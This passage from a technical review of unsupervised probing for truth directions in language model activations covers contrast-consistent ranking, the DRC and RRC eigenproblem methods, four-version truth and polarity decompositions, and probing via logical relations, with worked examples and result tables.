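where $x_n$ is the item's activation. The score $s_n^k$ stands for "item $n$ has at least rank $k$", counting from the bottom. An item with rank 2 out of 3 should therefore have the scores 1, 1, 0. If every rank occurs once, then all three items reach rank 1, two reach rank 2 and one reaches rank 3, so the columns should sum to 3, 2 and 1. The consistency term penalises departures from these sums, and the confidence term pushes every score towards 0 or 1. The table works this out for thresholds $b = (6, 2, -2)$.

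| Item | $\theta^\top x_n$ | At least rank 1 | At least rank 2 | At least rank 3 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 3 |
| India | 0 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 2 |
| Belgium | −4 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 1 |
| Column sum | | 2.88 | 2.00 | 1.00 | |
| Target | | 3 | 2 | 1 | |

The rank is the number of scores above 0.5. The column sums are close to their targets, so the consistency loss is small. Most of the remaining loss comes from the scores of 0.88 and 0.12.

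Swapping any two rows of the table leaves every column sum unchanged, so the loss is the same for all six orders of the three countries. Swapping scores likewise leaves the margin and triplet losses unchanged. Requiring the probe to be linear rules out few orders. An activation has hundreds of entries and a list has at most a few dozen items, so some direction will usually produce any given order. A probe trained on a single list can find the right order only if size is prominent in the activations, because training finds prominent directions first.

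Stoehr and colleagues trained on single lists in their main experiments. Their six datasets included Wikipedia lists (such as countries by size), adjectives ranked by intensity (from "small" to "microscopic") and product reviews ranked by how favourable they are. With DeBERTa (100 million parameters) and GPT-2 (124 million), CCR ranked items better than prompting the same model did. With MPT-7B (7 billion), the gap narrowed, and they claim only that probing is at least on a par with prompting. This comparison is now mainly of historical interest, because CCR had a clear advantage only over prompting very small models, and the advantage was already shrinking at a size that was modest even in 2023.

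The scoring also inflates every method's accuracy. Stoehr and colleagues count a ranking and its reverse as the same and keep whichever agrees better with the truth, so pairwise accuracy cannot fall below 50%. They note this, but random guessing scores higher than that on average. Under this scoring, random orderings have an average pairwise accuracy of 69% for four items and 66% for five, the length of the review lists.

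Their test on unseen lists is more convincing. They trained the probe on three quarters of the lists in a dataset and ranked the items in the rest, so an arbitrary order that fit the training lists would be of little use. CCR was not far behind supervised probes, especially on datasets with few lists, where Stoehr and colleagues suspect that the supervised probes overfitted. The direction carried over best between similar lists, such as those of adjectives or reviews. A direction shared by many lists of adjectives may well encode intensity, but it may have nothing to do with the size of countries.

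## Several concepts from several versions of one sentence

Schouten and Bloem (2025) look for several variables in the same activations, whereas contrast groups and rankings spread one variable over several texts. They start with the binary case, asking what CCS optimises, and replace the CCS loss with a single calculation that returns a list of candidate directions.

### What the confidence loss rewards

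In an ablation, Schouten and Bloem varied the terms of the CCS loss and compared the probe's weights with the top principal components. The confidence loss pulled the weights towards these high-variance directions.

For example, suppose a probe has weights of length one and no constant. The two texts of a pair have the values 1 and −1 along a "clean" direction and 5 and −3 along a "loud" one, with all signs reversed when the answer is "No". Only the clean values sum to zero, but they give outputs of 0.73 and 0.27 and a symmetric CCS loss of 0.07, while the loud values give outputs of 0.99 and 0.05 and a loss of only 0.002. Weights ten times as long would remove this disadvantage, since they would turn the clean values into 10 and −10, which have a loss near zero, but gradient descent would have to move the weights further to get there.

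The consistency loss alone is no better, because the values also cancel along any direction in which the activations do not vary. Schouten and Bloem therefore argue that a probe should maximise relative contrast consistency, which is how much of the original variance along a direction cancels when the members of each pair are summed. In their view, CCS pursues this goal only indirectly, and the confidence loss is an imperfect way to do so.

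### Sums, differences and two eigenproblems

Put the normalised activations of the "Yes" texts into a matrix $X^+$, with one row per question, and those of the "No" texts into $X^-$. The sum and difference matrices are

$$C = X^+ + X^-, \qquad D = X^+ - X^-$$

For a direction $\theta$, the entries of $C\theta$ are the sums within pairs, which should be small, and those of $D\theta$ are the differences, which should be large. The relative measure is

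$$r(\theta) = \frac{\|C\theta\|^2}{\|X^+\theta\|^2 + \|X^-\theta\|^2}$$

It is 0 when the two values in every pair are exact opposites, 1 when they are unrelated and 2 when they are equal.

Two further matrices make the rest easy. Let $S = X^{+\top}X^+ + X^{-\top}X^-$, which holds the variance of the texts themselves, and $K = X^{+\top}X^- + X^{-\top}X^+$, which holds the products of one text with its partner. Multiplying out gives

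$$C^\top C = S + K, \qquad D^\top D = S - K$$

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. For a symmetric matrix $M$, the unit vector $\theta$ that makes $\theta^\top M\theta$ largest is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

Difference-Relative Contrast (DRC) subtracts the original variance from that of the sums or the differences:

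$$(C^\top C - S)\,\theta = K\theta = \lambda\theta, \qquad (D^\top D - S)\,\theta = -K\theta = \mu\theta$$

The two problems have the same eigenvectors in opposite order, so looking for shrinking sums or growing differences gives the same directions. Ratio-Relative Contrast (RRC) divides instead of subtracting, and solves $C^\top C\,\theta = \lambda S\,\theta$. Its eigenvalues are the values of $r(\theta)$, and sums and differences again give the same directions. Schouten and Bloem had hoped for separate directions for classifying activations and for altering them, but neither version gives them.

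If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the values of the two texts along $\theta$, the quantity that DRC maximises is

$$-\theta^\top K\theta = -2\sum_i a_i b_i$$

This is the third term in the CRC-TPC objective, the one that corresponds to consistency. DRC drops the other two, which reward any direction with extreme values. The table adds a "one-sided" direction, along which only the "Yes" text varies, and compares the methods on a single pair.

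| Direction | Values | CCS loss | CRC-TPC, $(a-b)^2$ | DRC, $-2ab$ | RRC, $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1, −1 | 0.07 | 4 | 2 | 0.00 |
| Loud | 5, −3 | 0.002 | 64 | 30 | 0.12 |
| One-sided | 10, 0 | 0.25 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 |

CRC-TPC picks the one-sided direction, which carries no contrast between the two texts. DRC ignores variance unrelated to the contrast, but like CCS, it picks the direction with a large, imperfect contrast over the one with a small, perfect contrast. RRC picks the direction with the perfect contrast, and it is the only one of the four methods whose choice doesn't depend on the contrast's size.

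That insensitivity causes a problem when there are fewer texts than entries in an activation, because some directions then cancel perfectly by accident, and the ratio does not distinguish them from a real concept. For example, a thousand pairs make 2,000 texts, but a Llama-2-7b activation has 4,096 entries. The derivation of RRC also divides by a square root of $S$, which requires either at least as many texts as entries or some smoothing of $S$.

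DRC has two close relatives. Fry and colleagues had already proposed a loss built from the same sums and differences, which for a unit vector $\theta$ is proportional to

$$\lambda\|C\theta\|^2 - (1-\lambda)\|D\theta\|^2$$

Fry and colleagues reasoned that CCS needs a large difference between the two texts and a midpoint near zero, because a distant midpoint pushes both outputs to the same end of the sigmoid. The weight $\lambda$ balances these two requirements. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives CRC-TPC, and $\lambda = \tfrac12$ gives DRC. When they chose $\lambda$ for similarity to CCS, their probes averaged 71.8%, close to the 71.1% of CCS itself. Choosing it for accuracy raised the average to 75.6% but required labels. DRC requires no labels because it fixes $\lambda$ in advance.

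The other related method is Contrast-Consistent Reflection, which Schouten proposed earlier with other co-authors. It searches for a mirror that maps each "Yes" activation onto its "No" partner. With a squared error, the best mirror is perpendicular to the top DRC direction. VINC-S, a method from 2024, also reduces to an eigenproblem.

### Accuracy against CCS

Schouten and Bloem tested both methods on nine datasets, using layer 16 of Llama-2-7b. They took activations either from the answer token or from the full stop after it, and trained CCS from 30 random starts. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with the minimum, median and maximum for CCS. The last row gives the average of each column.

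| Dataset | DRC, answer | RRC | CRC-TPC | CCS | DRC, full stop | RRC | CRC-TPC | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 / 99 / 99 | 99 | 99 | 51 | 98 / 98 / 99 |
| Number comparisons | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 93 | 94 | 56 | 92 / 92 / 92 |
| Spanish translations | 98 | 98 | 98 | 99 / 99 / 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 / 99 / 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 / 94 / 94 | 93 | 93 | 53 | 92 / 93 / 93 |
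| IMDB reviews | 87 | 87 | 87 | 86 / 87 / 88 | 89 | 88 | 87 | 87 / 88 / 89 |
| EntailmentBank | 84 | 86 | 82 | 84 / 86 / 87 | 89 | 90 | 86 | 48 / 93 / 94 |
| SNLI | 82 | 73 | 77 | 49 / 86 / 90 | 87 | 87 | 81 | 81 / 85 / 93 |
| COPA | 53 | 52 | 54 | 51 / 55 / 68 | 48 | 47 | 49 | 47 / 47 / 52 |
| RTE | 50 | 50 | 49 | 46 / 50 / 61 | 58 | 56 | 58 | 45 / 57 / 68 |
| Mean | 83 | 82 | 82 | 79 / 84 / 87 | 84 | 84 | 69 | 77 / 84 / 87 |

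DRC and RRC are about as accurate as the median CCS run. Their advantage is that they give one result, whereas CCS gives thirty, one for each random start. On SNLI, an entailment dataset, CCS's accuracy on the answer token ranged from 49% to 90% depending only on the random start. On the two hardest datasets, DRC and RRC do no better than a typical CCS run, and the best CCS runs beat both.

The median is not quite a fair comparison, because in practice CCS users keep the run with the lowest loss, as Burns and colleagues did. The table does not give that run's accuracy.

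DRC improves most clearly on CRC-TPC at the full stop. The differences already contained the information, since the second principal component alone reached 97% on cities and 92% on Amazon reviews, and the fourth reached 94% on number comparisons. These components did not rank first because other variation was larger, as along the one-sided direction in the toy example. DRC discounts that variation.

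### Reading the eigenvalues

CCS returns one direction per run, while an eigenproblem returns a full set of directions, each with a score. In the second form of DRC above, the two texts of a pair have opposite values along directions with large positive eigenvalues and similar values along directions with large negative ones, such as a direction that represents their shared subject. If the contrast pairs differ in exactly one concept, and the model represents it along one direction, the top eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest.

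Schouten and Bloem found this pattern for the Amazon reviews. The eigenvalues for SNLI fall off much more gradually, and the datasets with flatter spectra are generally the ones on which CCS was unreliable. A plausible explanation is that when several directions are about equally good, the random start determines which one CCS finds. Users can therefore treat a flat spectrum, which they can compute without labels, as a warning that CCS may be unreliable.

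But the warning is rough, because Schouten and Bloem judged the top ten eigenvalues by eye and gave no threshold for when one stands out. A user could get a baseline by pairing each "Yes" text with the "No" text of a different question, which removes the contrast but keeps the overall variance. A single large eigenvalue also doesn't identify the concept behind it. The concept of interest can even be on the second eigenvector, as with COPA, a dataset on causes and effects.

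### Four versions of a sentence

With more than one direction available, researchers can deliberately include more than one contrast in the pairs. Schouten and Bloem used the "cities" dataset and wrote four versions of each statement, varying its polarity and the country it names. Let $p$ be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, and let $c$ be +1 if the statement names the correct country for the city and −1 otherwise. The product $pc$ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones.

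| Statement | $p$ | $c$ | $pc$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| The city of Paris is in Japan. | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| The city of Paris is not in Japan. | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The activation of each version can be written as

$$x_{p,c} = m + p\,u + c\,v + pc\,w$$

Here $m$ is the average of the four activations, $u$ represents polarity, $v$ represents whether the named country is right, and $w$ represents truth. Any four activations determine these four vectors, so the decomposition requires no assumption for a single city. For example, $w = \tfrac14(x_{+,+} - x_{+,-} - x_{-,+} + x_{-,-})$. The assumption is that $u$, $v$ and $w$ are roughly the same for every city.

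Four versions make six pairs:

| Pair | Difference | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| is in France, is not in France | $2(u+w)$ | polarity and truth |
| is in Japan, is not in Japan | $2(u-w)$ | polarity and truth |
| is in France, is in Japan | $2(v+w)$ | country and truth |
| is not in France, is not in Japan | $2(v-w)$ | country and truth |
| is in France, is not in Japan | $2(u+v)$ | polarity and country |
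| is not in France, is in Japan | $2(v-u)$ | polarity and country |

No pair isolates a single variable. Changing the country or adding "not" also changes the truth-value, and only changing both leaves it as it was. But each combination occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The outer product of a vector with itself, such as $uu^\top$, is the matrix that records its variance, and adding up the outer products of all six differences makes the mixed terms cancel:

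$$D^\top D = 16\,(uu^\top + vv^\top + ww^\top)$$

If $u$, $v$ and $w$ are perpendicular and differ in length, they are the eigenvectors of this matrix, and their eigenvalues are 16 times their squared lengths. If the lengths are 1, 2 and 3, the eigenvalues are 16, 64 and 144.

DRC also subtracts the variance of the texts themselves. Each text belongs to three of the six pairs, so it counts three times, and the result is

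$$D^\top D - 3S = 4\,(uu^\top + vv^\top + ww^\top) - 12\,mm^\top$$

The last term steers the method away from directions along which the cities themselves differ. Schouten and Bloem also start from the sum of the four versions, which equals $4m$, and get the same matrix with its sign reversed.

They plotted held-out statements along the top three eigenvectors. The first ($w$ in the notation above) separated true statements from false ones, the second ($v$) separated them by whether the unnegated claim was true, and the third ($u$) separated affirmative statements from negated ones. The two binary variables, truth and polarity, took three directions because the model also represents whether they agree, which they do exactly when the statement names the right country.

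In principle, the calculation also works with more variables or more values per variable. Three binary variables would need eight versions and 28 pairs per sentence, and could have up to seven directions. One could also use three countries per city. Schouten and Bloem tried only two variables with two values each.

### The supervised account of truth and polarity

They designed the experiment to replicate a supervised result. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, wanted to know why probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. With $\tau = \pm 1$ for true and false, they approximate the activation of a statement in dataset $i$ as

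$$\hat a = \mu_i + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

and estimate $t_G$ and $t_P$ from labels by least squares. They call $t_G$ the general truth direction and $t_P$ the polarity-sensitive truth direction. The latter runs from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones.

Since $\tau = pc$, it follows that $\tau p = c$. So $t_G$ is $w$, and $t_P$ is $v$.

| Direction | Positive for | Eigenvector in the label-free test | Supervised counterpart |
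|---|---|---|---|
| $w$ | true statements | first | $t_G$ |
| $v$ | statements naming the right country, with or without "not" | second | $t_P$ |
| $u$ | affirmative statements | third | absorbed into the averages $\mu_i$ |

The two accounts differ in the number of directions only because they take averages differently. Bürger and colleagues keep affirmative and negated statements in separate datasets, each with its own $\mu_i$, so their formula doesn't need $u$. Their final classifier does use a polarity direction, which it learns separately, because the threshold between true and false differs slightly for affirmative and negated statements.

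They used statements on six topics, from chemical symbols to Spanish vocabulary, and found similar results in several model families. In layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, a random true statement scored higher along $t_G$ than a random false one with probability 0.98. They also averaged out everything unrelated to truth and computed principal components of the rest. The first two explained over 60% of the remaining variance, though only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations. Adding German translations and statements joined by "and" or "or" did not produce a third important component.

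Some statements have little or no $v$. Comparisons such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" separated along $t_G$ but not along $t_P$. Bürger and colleagues claim only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions.

The mapping also explains the failure they set out to understand. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns $w + v$, because $pc$ and $c$ are equal when $p$ is +1. The corresponding direction for negated statements is $w - v$. The product of the two is

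$$(w+v)^\top(w-v) = \|w\|^2 - \|v\|^2$$

So the probe also works on negated statements if $w$ is longer than $v$, gives no useful answer if the lengths are equal, and gets negated statements backwards if $v$ is longer.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) gives an example of the backwards case. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, an affirmative truth direction ranked true statements above false ones with probability 0.981 when the statements were affirmative but only 0.079 when they were negated. The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415. If $v$ and $w$ are perpendicular, this cosine makes $v$ about one and a half times as long as $w$.

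The eigenproblem should then find $v$ first, and Vicidomini found that it did. With both polarities in the data, the top component of the differences between true and false statements had a cosine of 0.959 with $t_P$ and 0.157 with $t_G$. The method recovered the direction for whether the unnegated claim is right. Vicidomini describes this as recovering the polarity direction without polarity labels, but that name is misleading, because each difference is between statements of the same polarity and $u$ cancels out.

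### When the eigenvectors mix the concepts

The order of the eigenvectors therefore does not show which one is truth. Truth came first in Llama-2-7b and second in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the order can change within a single model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) followed both directions through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and $t_G$ about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about a third, and in the middle layers $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$. Consistent with this, probes trained on affirmative statements gave almost completely reversed predictions on negated statements in layers 4 to 10, but transferred well in later layers.

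Somewhere around layer 12, the two directions have equal lengths. There the method still finds the plane they span, but it can't reliably find the concepts' directions within it. If $v$ and $w$ are perpendicular and equally long, $vv^\top + ww^\top$ stretches every direction in their plane by the same amount, so any pair of perpendicular directions in that plane is an equally good answer, and the pair the method returns depends on noise. One possible pair is $w + v$ and $w - v$, the separate truth directions for affirmative and negated statements.

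How close the lengths must be for this to matter depends on the data. Bürger and colleagues also worked at layer 12, in the slightly older Llama 3 8B, and their first two principal components had cosines of 0.98 and 0.97 with $t_G$ and $t_P$, so the lengths evidently differed enough to separate the two directions. A user without labels can at least look for neighbouring eigenvalues of similar size and repeat the analysis at other layers.

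Concepts that are not perpendicular also get mixed, even when their lengths differ. Take $w = (2, 0)$ and $v = (1, 1)$, which are 45 degrees apart. Then

$$ww^\top + vv^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top eigenvector is 13 degrees from $w$, which is tolerable. The other eigenvector has to be perpendicular to it and ends up 58 degrees from $v$.

Schouten and Bloem conclude that "there are three orthogonal directions" in Llama-2 that together encode truth and polarity. The plots support the claim that three dimensions encode the two variables. They are no evidence that the three directions are perpendicular in the model, because a symmetric matrix always has perpendicular eigenvectors, whatever data went into it.

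Simple averages would be a better test. Schouten and Bloem knew $p$ and $c$ for every statement, so they could have computed $u$, $v$ and $w$ directly and measured the angles between them. The figures from Bürger and colleagues allow a rough check. Their principal components are perpendicular by construction, but $t_G$ and $t_P$ need not be. Given the cosines of 0.98 and 0.97, $t_G$ and $t_P$ can be at most about 26 degrees away from perpendicular.

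The rest of the evidence for the multi-variable method is also thin. It consists of plots, without accuracies, for one dataset and one model from 2023. Using a single topic is a particular weakness, because a direction found from cities alone may include features that track truth only within that topic. When Bürger and colleagues removed both of their directions from the activations, true and false statements about cities were still linearly separable, apparently because of such features.

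The plots also do not show whether the model uses the directions. Some supervised experiments with interventions offer indirect evidence. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that a negation direction taken from English flips polarity in four languages, with success rates of 48 to 100% for adding negation and 77 to 99% for removing it. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) studies how models judge whether one sentence follows from another. It finds one subspace for whether the two sentences describe the same event and another for whether their polarities match, and changing both together works more reliably than changing either alone. These results make it more plausible that models handle polarity and content as separate variables, but they do not test the directions that DRC found.

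### What one must know to build the groups

The calculation itself uses remarkably little information. Adding up all pairs within a group gives

$$D^\top D = N \sum_{j=1}^{N} (x_j - m)(x_j - m)^\top$$

where $N$ is the number of versions. This is $N$ times the scatter of the texts around their group's average, and it stays the same if one shuffles the versions within each group. Apart from the correction for overall variance, the method is principal component analysis after subtracting each city's average. It needs to know which four texts belong together but not which are true or negated.

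Vicidomini proves a similar result for pairs, where swapping "true" and "false" within any pair leaves the axis unchanged. Vicidomini also distinguishes three places where supervision can enter. Building the dataset requires knowing which version is correct. Estimating the axis requires only that the two versions differ in truth-value. Choosing the orientation and scoring the result require labels again.

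The four-version design depends heavily on knowledge at the building stage, because one of the two countries must be the right one. Suppose a user picks two countries at random from a list of 200. In 99% of groups, both will be wrong. Then $c$ is −1 throughout, and the sum over the six pairs becomes

$$D^\top D = 16\,(u - w)(u - w)^\top$$

Every affirmative statement is false and every negated one is true, so only one direction is left, and it combines truth with polarity. The method cannot separate the two, no matter how many cities the user adds.

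Statements paired with their own negations avoid most of this. "The city of Paris is in Japan" and "The city of Paris is not in Japan" have opposite truth-values, whether or not the user knows which is true. If the named country is right half the time, subtracting the averages of affirmative and negated statements separately leaves $c(v + w)$ for the affirmative text and $c(v - w)$ for the negated one. Their sum is $2cv$ and their difference is $2cw$, so binary DRC puts $w$ at the top of the list and $v$ at the bottom. Bürger and colleagues trained CCS on such pairs. For someone who wants only truth, pairs need fewer versions of each sentence than four-version groups and isolate truth better. The larger groups are useful for finding $u$ and $v$ as well.

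A user must still name the directions. Four unnamed clusters again leave 24 ways to assign the names. The word "not" is visible in the text, so the user can identify the polarity direction and its sign without labels, which leaves four possibilities. Of the two remaining directions, truth is the one along which a statement and its negation fall on opposite sides. The user then only has to determine which end is true, as in binary CCS.

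### Which averages to subtract

Binary CCS subtracts separate averages from the "Yes" and "No" texts to remove the effect of the ending. The same step can ruin a multi-variable analysis, because it also removes any part of the concepts that the averages contain. In the model above, the average activation of all texts with a given $p$ and $c$ is $\bar m + pu + cv + pcw$, where $\bar m$ is the average over all cities and versions. Subtracting this average removes all three directions, $u$, $v$ and $w$. The table compares the options for a dataset in which all four versions occur equally often.

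| Averages taken over | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| All texts together | none of the three | $u$, $v$, $w$ |
| Affirmative and negated statements separately | $u$ | $v$, $w$ |
| Right and wrong countries separately | $v$ | $u$, $w$ |
| Each of the four versions, with the right country always listed first | $u$, $v$, $w$ | nothing |
| Each of the four versions, with the countries in random order | $u$ | $v$, $w$ |

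The last two rows use the same texts and differ only in how the user sorts them. If the right country always comes first, the position in the list determines the value of $c$, and the averages absorb it. Random order prevents this, for the same reason that binary CCS needs "Yes" to be the right answer about half the time.

Polarity appears in Schouten and Bloem's third eigenvector, so their normalisation cannot have removed it. Normalising with a separate average for each polarity is better when polarity is a nuisance, and using one overall average is better when it is a target. The user therefore has to decide which variables count as concepts before the analysis, even though the eigenproblem that follows uses no labels.

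## Several concepts from logical relations between sentences

The four-version groups need every combination of two variables, but sentences can also be logically related without forming such a group. For example, "Grass is green and snow is white" can be true only if both halves are. In 2023 Kaarel Hänni, writing for a team of six, proposed using any such relation to probe without labels. The user lists the relations a set of concepts must satisfy and then searches the activations for features that satisfy them.

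The idea resembles Ramsification, a technique from the philosophy of science. Ramsification takes a theory with undefined terms ("Electrons have charge. Electrons cause lightning.") and gives the terms whatever meanings make the theory as true as possible. Some convoluted meanings will always fit too. Hänni hopes to exclude most of them by restricting the search to features a trained network has learned.

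### From relations to a loss

Let $f_c(x)$ be the value of a candidate feature for concept $c$ on text $x$. For each relation $j$, the user collects a set $T_j$ of small groups of texts to which it applies, and rewrites it as an expression $r_j$ that should equal zero. The loss is a weighted sum of squares:

$$L = \sum_j \lambda_j \sum_{t \in T_j} r_j(t)^2$$

The weights $\lambda_j$ set the importance of each relation. The user can add terms for other properties, such as a reward for variance to exclude features that are the same for every text.

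CCS is the case with one concept and one relation, negation. Each group contains a statement $Q$ and its negation, and the consistency loss is the square of $r = 1 - f(Q) - f(\neg Q)$. CCS adds the confidence loss as an extra term. Supervised probing is also a case, in which each label $y$ is a separate relation, $f(x) = y$. Hänni therefore places supervised and unsupervised probes on one scale, according to how many relations the user has to specify.

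The last step is to look for other features that would also have a low loss, and to add relations that exclude them.

### What negation leaves open

Let $A$ be "Cats are mammals" and $B$ be "Iron is a gas". A probe scores both sentences, "A and B", "A or B", and the negations of all four. Treating the scores as probabilities, the recipe gives two further losses:

$$L_{\text{and}} = \max\big(0,\, p(A \wedge B) - p(A)\big)^2 + \max\big(0,\, p(A \wedge B) - p(B)\big)^2$$

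$$L_{\text{or}} = \big[p(A \vee B) - p(A) - p(B) + p(A \wedge B)\big]^2$$

The first penalises a probe that assigns "A and B" a higher probability than either A or B. The second adds the probabilities of A and B and subtracts the probability that both are true, which would otherwise count twice. In the table, every negation gets one minus the score of the sentence it negates, so the negation loss is always zero.

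| Assignment | A | B | A and B | A or B | Negation | $L_{\text{and}}$ | $L_{\text{or}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compounds scrambled | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct, but reversed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "True" only if the sentence contains "and" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Both facts wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

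The negation constraint alone allows all six rows. If the scores must be 0 or 1, it allows $2^4 = 16$ assignments, and adding the other relations reduces these to four, one for each combination of truth-values for $A$ and $B$.

The reversed row shows a gain over CCS, whose loss is the same whichever end of the probe means "true". Reversing a probe makes "and" behave like "or", which $L_{\text{and}}$ penalises. Burns and colleagues suggested using this to choose the orientation after training, whereas here it would be part of training. It works only if some pairs contain one true and one false statement. If $A$ and $B$ are both true or both false, all four sentences have the same truth-value, so $L_{\text{and}}$ doesn't penalise the reversed assignment.

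The last two rows are more of a problem because the relations do not exclude them. The undecided probe passes, so the method still needs a confidence term. The probe with both facts wrong passes because logic only constrains whether judgements are consistent with each other. A person who thinks that iron is a gas and cats are not mammals can be consistent, and a feature that tracked that person's opinions would satisfy every relation here. Farquhar and colleagues' objection to CCS therefore still applies, although the relations do exclude many arbitrary features.

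### Modus ponens

Hänni first treats the scores as degrees of truth, $t$, and asks for consistency with every inference rule of a logic. For propositional logic, one rule is enough: modus ponens, which infers $Q$ from $P$ and "if $P$ then $Q$". At least one of $P$, $P \to Q$ and $\neg Q$ must then be false, which gives

$$L_{\text{mp}} = \min\big\{t(P),\; t(P \to Q),\; 1 - t(Q)\big\}^2$$

The loss is 1 if a probe accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion. Hänni is unsure how to treat values between 0 and 1, and the choice matters. Scores of 0.9 for $P$, 0.8 for $P \to Q$ and 0.7 for $Q$ have a loss of 0.09, yet they are perfectly consistent as probabilities. Probability theory only requires that $p(Q) \ge p(P) + p(P \to Q) - 1$, so a probabilistic version would be

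$$L_{\text{mp}}^{\text{prob}} = \max\big(0,\; p(P) + p(P \to Q) - 1 - p(Q)\big)^2$$

In the example, this stays at zero until the score of $Q$ drops below 0.7.

Modus ponens excludes only one of the eight combinations of truth-values for its three sentences. It also doesn't fix the probe's orientation. A reversed probe would violate it only if $P$ and $P \to Q$ were false and $Q$ were true, but a false $P$ makes $P \to Q$ true in propositional logic. Hänni's definition of consistency fixes the orientation by also requiring that axioms get the value 1. Sentences such as "If cats are mammals, then cats are mammals" are in effect labelled examples that require no knowledge of the world. However, normalising these sentences by subtracting a separate average would remove their truth component, because they are all true.

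### Coherent probabilities

In Hänni's second version, the scores are probabilities. They are coherent if one can assign weights to the possible ways the world could be, so that each sentence's probability is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, a guide to a paper on logic and probability, lists three conditions. Logical truths have probability 1, contradictions have probability 0, and for any two sentences

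$$P(\varphi) = P(\varphi \wedge \psi) + P(\varphi \wedge \neg\psi)$$

The corresponding loss is

$$L_{\text{split}} = \big[p(\varphi) - p(\varphi \wedge \psi) - p(\varphi \wedge \neg\psi)\big]^2$$

Readers of the walkthrough noticed that the conditions, as written, don't force "A and B" to have the same probability as "B and A". The two sentences are logically equivalent, but they are different texts and give the probe different activations, so the loss also needs a term for equivalent sentences. With that term added, the negation relation follows from the others, because the equation reduces to $1 = P(\psi) + P(\neg\psi)$ when $\varphi$ is a logical truth.

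The new conditions also constrain the scale of the scores. Hänni points out that the CCS constraints still hold if the scores are stretched symmetrically around 0.5, for example by moving 0.6 to 0.9 and 0.4 to 0.1. But such a stretch can violate the new conditions. If two statements cannot both be true and each has probability 0.3, then "one or the other" has probability 0.6. If the stretch moves 0.3 to 0.05 and 0.6 to 0.9, the two statements' scores add up to 0.1 instead of 0.9. A probe that satisfied these relations on enough sentences would more plausibly be measuring probabilities than a CCS probe.

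All of this assumes that the model represents the sentences according to their strict logical meanings. Hänni worries that ordinary language barely distinguishes "supposing P, Q" from "P and Q" and "P implies Q", so the losses might impose a relation that the model doesn't represent. The suggested remedy is a small, curated set of sentences, such as "and" and "or" combinations of claims that a famous building's height lies between two values.

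### Utilities and conserved quantities

The recipe is not specific to truth. Suppose that a model assigns utilities to outcomes. A supervised probe would need to know those utilities, but expected-utility theory provides a relation without them. The utility of a lottery that gives $L$ with probability $q$ and $M$ otherwise is the weighted average of the two utilities, so the loss is

$$L_{\text{util}} = \big[f(qL + (1-q)M) - q f(L) - (1-q) f(M)\big]^2$$

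Hänni also gives the main objection, which is that the expected value of any random variable satisfies this relation. If a coin toss decides whether the prize is a week in Lisbon or a week in Oslo, the expected temperature is halfway between the two cities' temperatures, and the expected hotel bill is halfway between the two bills. The negative of utility also satisfies the relation, so a probe could rank the outcomes from worst to best. Hänni suggests prompting or fine-tuning the model to make utility more prominent, but the method would then rely on prominence to single out utility, which the relation was meant to do.

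The other example is a network trained to predict how a physical system evolves. Energy and momentum stay constant over time but differ between systems. One can therefore search for several uncorrelated features that do not change from one state to the next but vary across random starting states. For a linear feature with direction $\theta$, this means making the ratio

$$\frac{\|(X' - X)\,\theta\|^2}{\|X\theta\|^2}$$

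small, where the rows of $X$ are the centred activations for a set of states and those of $X'$ are the activations one step later. The calculation is close to the RRC of Schouten and Bloem, with differences over time instead of sums within pairs.

Hänni asks whether such a search would find the familiar quantities or only linear combinations of them. The formula suggests combinations. If the directions for energy and momentum both have a ratio of zero, then so does every mixture of the two. Requiring uncorrelated features does not help, because if energy $E$ and momentum $p$ are uncorrelated and scaled to equal variance, then

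$$\text{Cov}(E + p,\; E - p) = \text{Var}(E) - \text{Var}(p) = 0$$

So $E + p$ and $E - p$ pass the same test. The search can find the subspace that contains the conserved quantities but cannot identify the individual quantities within it, just as the eigenproblem could not separate truth from the other variables when their directions had equal lengths.

These weaknesses matter most for the post's boldest suggestion, searching for a model's beliefs and goals together by using the relations that should hold between them under a theory of rational action. Hänni places this under the "hyperoptimistic limit". More generally, Hänni thinks a search that uses too few relations finds something else, while one that uses too many may look for a structure that the model does not have.

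### What anyone has tested

The post reports no experiments on the new relations. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used one relation beyond negation, conjunction, to orient a CCS probe.

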